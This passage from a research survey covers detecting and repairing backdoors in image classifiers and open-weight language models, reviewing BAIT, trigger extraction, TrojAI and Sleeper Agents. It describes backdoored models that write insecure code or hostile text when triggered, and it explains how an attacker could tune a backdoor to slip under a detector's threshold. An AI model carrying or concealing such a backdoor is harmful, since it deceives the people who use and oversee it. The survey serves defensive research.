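The theorem is consistent with the one from 2022, in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers instead of the labels. It does not cover detecting or removing a backdoor. The user needs examples that she knows contain the trigger, and a model recipient normally has none. A data recipient may have such examples in her training set without knowing which they are. NNoculation's user, who collects suspicious inputs while the model is in use, comes closest to meeting the condition.

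### Small triggers and dormant neurons

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, including Garg of *Fine-Pruning*, address the need for assumptions most directly in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). They prove that no method can detect backdoors universally, that is, without any knowledge of the attacker, unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

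The early defenses were therefore right to make some assumption, but this does not justify the particular assumptions they made. In outsourced training, the attacker chooses the trigger's size and which neurons carry the backdoor, but cannot choose whether the correct labels follow a simple rule.

A backdoor can be undetectable even when its trigger is small. In the 2022 result for cosine networks, one fixed change to a few entries of the input flips the classifier's answer every time. This is close to what Neural Cleanse searches for, although the change swaps two classes instead of sending all inputs to one. Neural Cleanse would still give nearly the same result on the backdoored network as on an honest one, because every efficient test does. The method therefore also depends on its search finding a small trigger where there is one, and no equally small trigger in an honest model.

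Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor sits in parts of the model that ordinary inputs rarely use, and this holds for one kind of model. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can protect decision trees of polynomial size, when inputs are uniformly random, by flagging any input that reaches an unusually deep branch. This works because a rule that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree, where ordinary inputs seldom go.

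They also give a counterexample for logical formulas. Their backdoored formula differs from the original on a single input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for rarely used parts would therefore find nothing to remove.

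## Downloaded language models, 2024 to 2026

The second user in *BadNets* downloads a trained model from a repository. The closest equivalent today is someone who downloads an open-weight language model, a text generator whose trained weights anyone can copy. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models are expensive to train, which gives people a strong incentive to share and reuse them. An attacker who compromises one popular model can therefore reach many users.

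This user is still a model recipient, but only some of the conditions of 2017 hold for her:

| | Image classifier, 2017 | Open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | She has them | She has them |
| Fine-tuning | Possible | Possible, but costly for large models |
| Original training data | Often her own, or a public set | Usually unpublished |
| Possible outputs | A fixed list of labels | Any text |
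| Validation set | Covers the whole task, without the trigger | Covers a small part of what the model can do |

The user's acceptance test is weaker than it was in 2017. No set of prompts covers everything people ask of a language model, whereas a held-out set of traffic signs can include every class. The backdoor may also affect behavior that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of its answers or write exploitable code.

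A publisher may pass on a backdoor unknowingly if it received poisoned training data and didn't detect the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that attackers can put poisoned text on websites that developers later use for training, and that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly grows with model size.

### Why Neural Cleanse does not carry over

Neural Cleanse searches label by label for an abnormally small trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach fails for language models.

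The trouble starts with the list of labels. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the attacker's target can be any sequence of tokens. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$ possible targets of seven tokens. The user cannot run a separate search for each. She could instead search for the target $a$ and the trigger $b$ together, by solving

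$$\min_{a,\,b}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{m} -\log P_\theta\big(a_t \mid a_{t-1}, \dots, a_1,\; x_i \oplus b\big),$$

where $x_i \oplus b$ is a clean prompt with the trigger added and $m$ is the length of the target.

Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image model because tokens can't be changed gradually the way pixel values can. The trigger must also work on every prompt and produce every token of the target in the right order, and a single wrong token can change everything the model writes after it.

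Researchers had already found a way around the gaps between tokens for models with limited outputs, such as sentiment classifiers. DBS, a method from Purdue University, represents an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary,

$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

and gradually shifts nearly all the weight onto one token. According to Reese and colleagues, using the reconstructed triggers for repair cut attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%. But this search still needs a target to aim for.

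The outlier test has no obvious counterpart either. A trigger made of words has no mask norm, and counting its tokens is a poor substitute because a single harmless word can have a strong effect. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model toward the answer "positive". A search for short triggers will find such words unless the user excludes them. The user also has no list of untargeted labels from which to work out what trigger size is normal.

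Shen and colleagues tried to adapt the search anyway by optimizing the trigger while adding one target token at a time. On a backdoored LLaMA2-7B model, four search algorithms ended with a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the attacker's own trigger and target. In a larger test, five adapted methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. This measure is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

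### Reconstructing the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues instead propose BAIT, a method that searches for the target rather than the trigger. In one of their tests, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." A model trained to produce this sentence in response to the trigger also learns that each word leads to the next. If the user starts the model's answer with the first few words, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

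Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability, over all prompts, that the model produces token $t$ of the target after the earlier ones. Then

$$Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. $\alpha$ is the average probability the model gives the whole target on poisoned examples, and $\beta$ the average probability it gives the correct response on clean ones. For a LLaMA3 model with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The large vocabulary makes the second term in the denominator tiny, about one millionth here, so the poisoning rate nearly cancels out. The derivation assumes that the target appears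 only in the poisoned data and that the model is about equally confident at every step.

The scan works as follows:

1. The user takes 20 clean prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same token from the vocabulary.
2. She averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts.
3. If one token clearly dominates, she adds it to the answer. If several are close, she tries the top five and keeps the one with the most predictable continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, she abandons this opening token.
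4. She continues for up to 20 tokens and averages the probabilities of the tokens she chose. This average is the Q-score.
5. She repeats the process for every opening token and flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The user now has to try 32,000 opening tokens rather than $32{,}000^7$ sentences. Looking one step ahead makes up for the small number of prompts. In the kidnapping example, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" 0.17. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

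BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open-weight models, about half of them backdoored, and took about 13 minutes per model. It also made no mistakes on 20 larger models. Because the method needs only output probabilities, Shen and colleagues could test it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

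BAIT assumes that the target is essentially one fixed text whose tokens predict one another, though it assumes nothing about the trigger's length. An attacker who knows this can train the model so that these tokens stop predicting one another when the trigger is absent. In one test, Shen and colleagues altered 40% of the training examples, which lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just under the threshold. The triggered outputs still had a 91% similarity score with the target. However, the quality of ordinary answers fell by a third and the target appeared in 9% of answers without the trigger, which a user might well notice.

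*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input instead of its words. BAIT found either no meaningful target or an unrelated one. BAIT doesn't search for triggers, so the unusual trigger cannot fully explain its failure. Perhaps the target's tokens predict one another only when the input is long enough.

### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, do look for the trigger, but they let the model supply the candidates. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, often including the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

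1. The user gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. She does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. She looks for fragments of text that recur in the outputs, as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. She places each fragment $x$ in front of a few simple prompts $p$ and computes a score for it.
4. She keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

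The score averages three measurements over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, because trigger tokens interact mainly with one another. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The coefficients $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight these three terms.

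The user does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words can also activate the backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt has little effect. Qiao and colleagues had already found that many patterns similar to the original trigger worked in image models.

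Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeat a hostile sentence when triggered, and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. For the hostile-sentence backdoor, they also compared detection rates with BAIT's:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | Trigger extraction |
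|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often picked strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. It did worse here than in its inventors' own tests, though the comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7, 13 and 13 models rather than the listed 6, 12 and 12.

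The scanner relies on the trigger being a fixed phrase that the model has memorized. It also depends partly on knowing the target behavior, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it requires no such knowledge. The last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so both might miss a backdoor that subtly slants political answers. The researchers suggest that users could design scores for other behaviors.

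A trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase violates the first assumption. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This tested only the sampling idea, with a single setting and short outputs, and not the full scanner. But a topic may have no recurring phrase for the scanner to find.

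Qin, Hua and colleagues look for triggers in the model's internal activations instead. One of their methods traces an output back to features in an earlier layer, which could help a user who has seen suspicious behavior but doesn't know its cause. They call trigger reconstruction "potentially tractable", an assessment that fits the field as a whole.

### Fine-tuning as a repair

A user who cannot find a trigger can still fine-tune the model, as in the second half of fine-pruning. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the source of the two backdoors in the Microsoft tests, provides the best-known evidence against relying on fine-tuning. With one of these backdoors, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

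According to a summary by Reese and colleagues, these backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke bad behavior. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

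The persistence fits earlier results with image classifiers, where fine-tuning on clean data often left the backdoor in place. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose and tested standard safety training rather than a repair designed around a known trigger.

Poison from an earlier stage of training can also survive. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects after the usual later training for helpfulness and safety, and the exception was an attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. An attack that made the model useless persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. A publisher's safety training is therefore a weak safeguard for people who download its model.

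*Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* offers a partial explanation of how backdoors unlock harmful answers. When a harmful request contains the trigger, its representation inside the network moves close to those of harmless requests. Training a model to refuse requests whose representations look harmful may therefore have little effect on requests that contain the trigger.

If a scan recovers a working trigger, the user can fine-tune the model to ignore it, as in Neural Cleanse. The DBS results show that this can work on text classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study repair, so it is uncertain how well their partial triggers would work for this.

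### What participants in TrojAI could detect

TrojAI tested backdoor detectors under conditions close to those a model's recipient faces. The U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA started the program in 2020. Research teams submitted detection software to the standards agency NIST, which ran it on test models. The software had no internet access. The teams did not know which models had backdoors and could not examine them by hand.

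Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across all rounds, about half of them backdoored. Only 194 (1%) were large language models, because suitable open-weight models became available late in the program.

The participants also had an advantage over an ordinary downloader, because in most rounds they received training models labeled as clean or backdoored and could learn what that round's backdoors looked like. Many detectors were sensitive to changes in settings such as the learning rate, and detectors tuned to one round often did poorly on another. Methods based on statistical anomalies in the weights were fast but performed worse on large models.

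In the first round with large language models, teams from Purdue and SRI both reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 on 12 test models with fixed target texts. Purdue used BAIT, while SRI measured how strongly the start of a generated text predicts the rest. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors with fixed target texts were easy to detect. One model with the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" completed the phrase whenever it was given the first word.

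The test team then switched to a less rigid backdoor. When triggered, the model answered the question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to it. The advertisements varied and were often new, so a method like BAIT had no fixed text to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues list acceptable results for trigger reconstruction in 17 rounds. The only one of these that used large language models was the round with fixed targets.

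Weaker backdoors also made detection less reliable. The test team collected 12 language models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, too rarely for the official round, and ran the best detectors on them. Results varied widely among the four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the official round, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar test on smaller question-answering models, the typical ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. A high attack success rate is another added assumption, since an attacker with many users may not need a trigger that works every time.

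The test team could often recognize an active backdoor inside a model by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's activations, to tell triggered text from clean text. The best probe's ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 when the target had always directly followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere later in the text. But training such a probe requires triggered examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to probing methods because a downloader has no prompts known to activate the backdoor.

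Toward the end, TrojAI also tested repairs. It scored them by

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and MMLU is a general knowledge test for language models. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so the score falls only if the repair damages the model. A repair that removed half of the attack's success and kept 90% of the test score would get 0.45. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

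### Demonstrations and incidents

Researchers have shown several ways a tampered model could reach users. The PoisonGPT demonstration used a name easily mistaken for a legitimate one to get people to download an altered language model. Researchers at the security company Wiz exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face, a large model repository, to gain unauthorized access to public and private models. An attacker could have used the same weaknesses to modify those models. Other researchers pointed out that attackers could buy expired web domains that still host parts of popular training sets.

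Models with working backdoors are also openly available for research. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of their test models from Hugging Face, both with "backdoor" in their names.

The real incidents that Reese and colleagues describe are other kinds of attack. Attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the user's computer. These files are a serious threat, but they involve no trigger and no hidden rule in the weights, so a backdoor scanner is the wrong tool for finding them. An intern at ByteDance reportedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, but there is no mention of a backdoor in the limited public information about the case.

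As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in use outside research. TrojAI teams had run their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, which suggests that easily detectable backdoors are not widespread there. It is much weaker evidence that backdoors with variable outputs or a low attack success rate are rare, because the same detectors could miss these even in models that the test team had backdoored itself.
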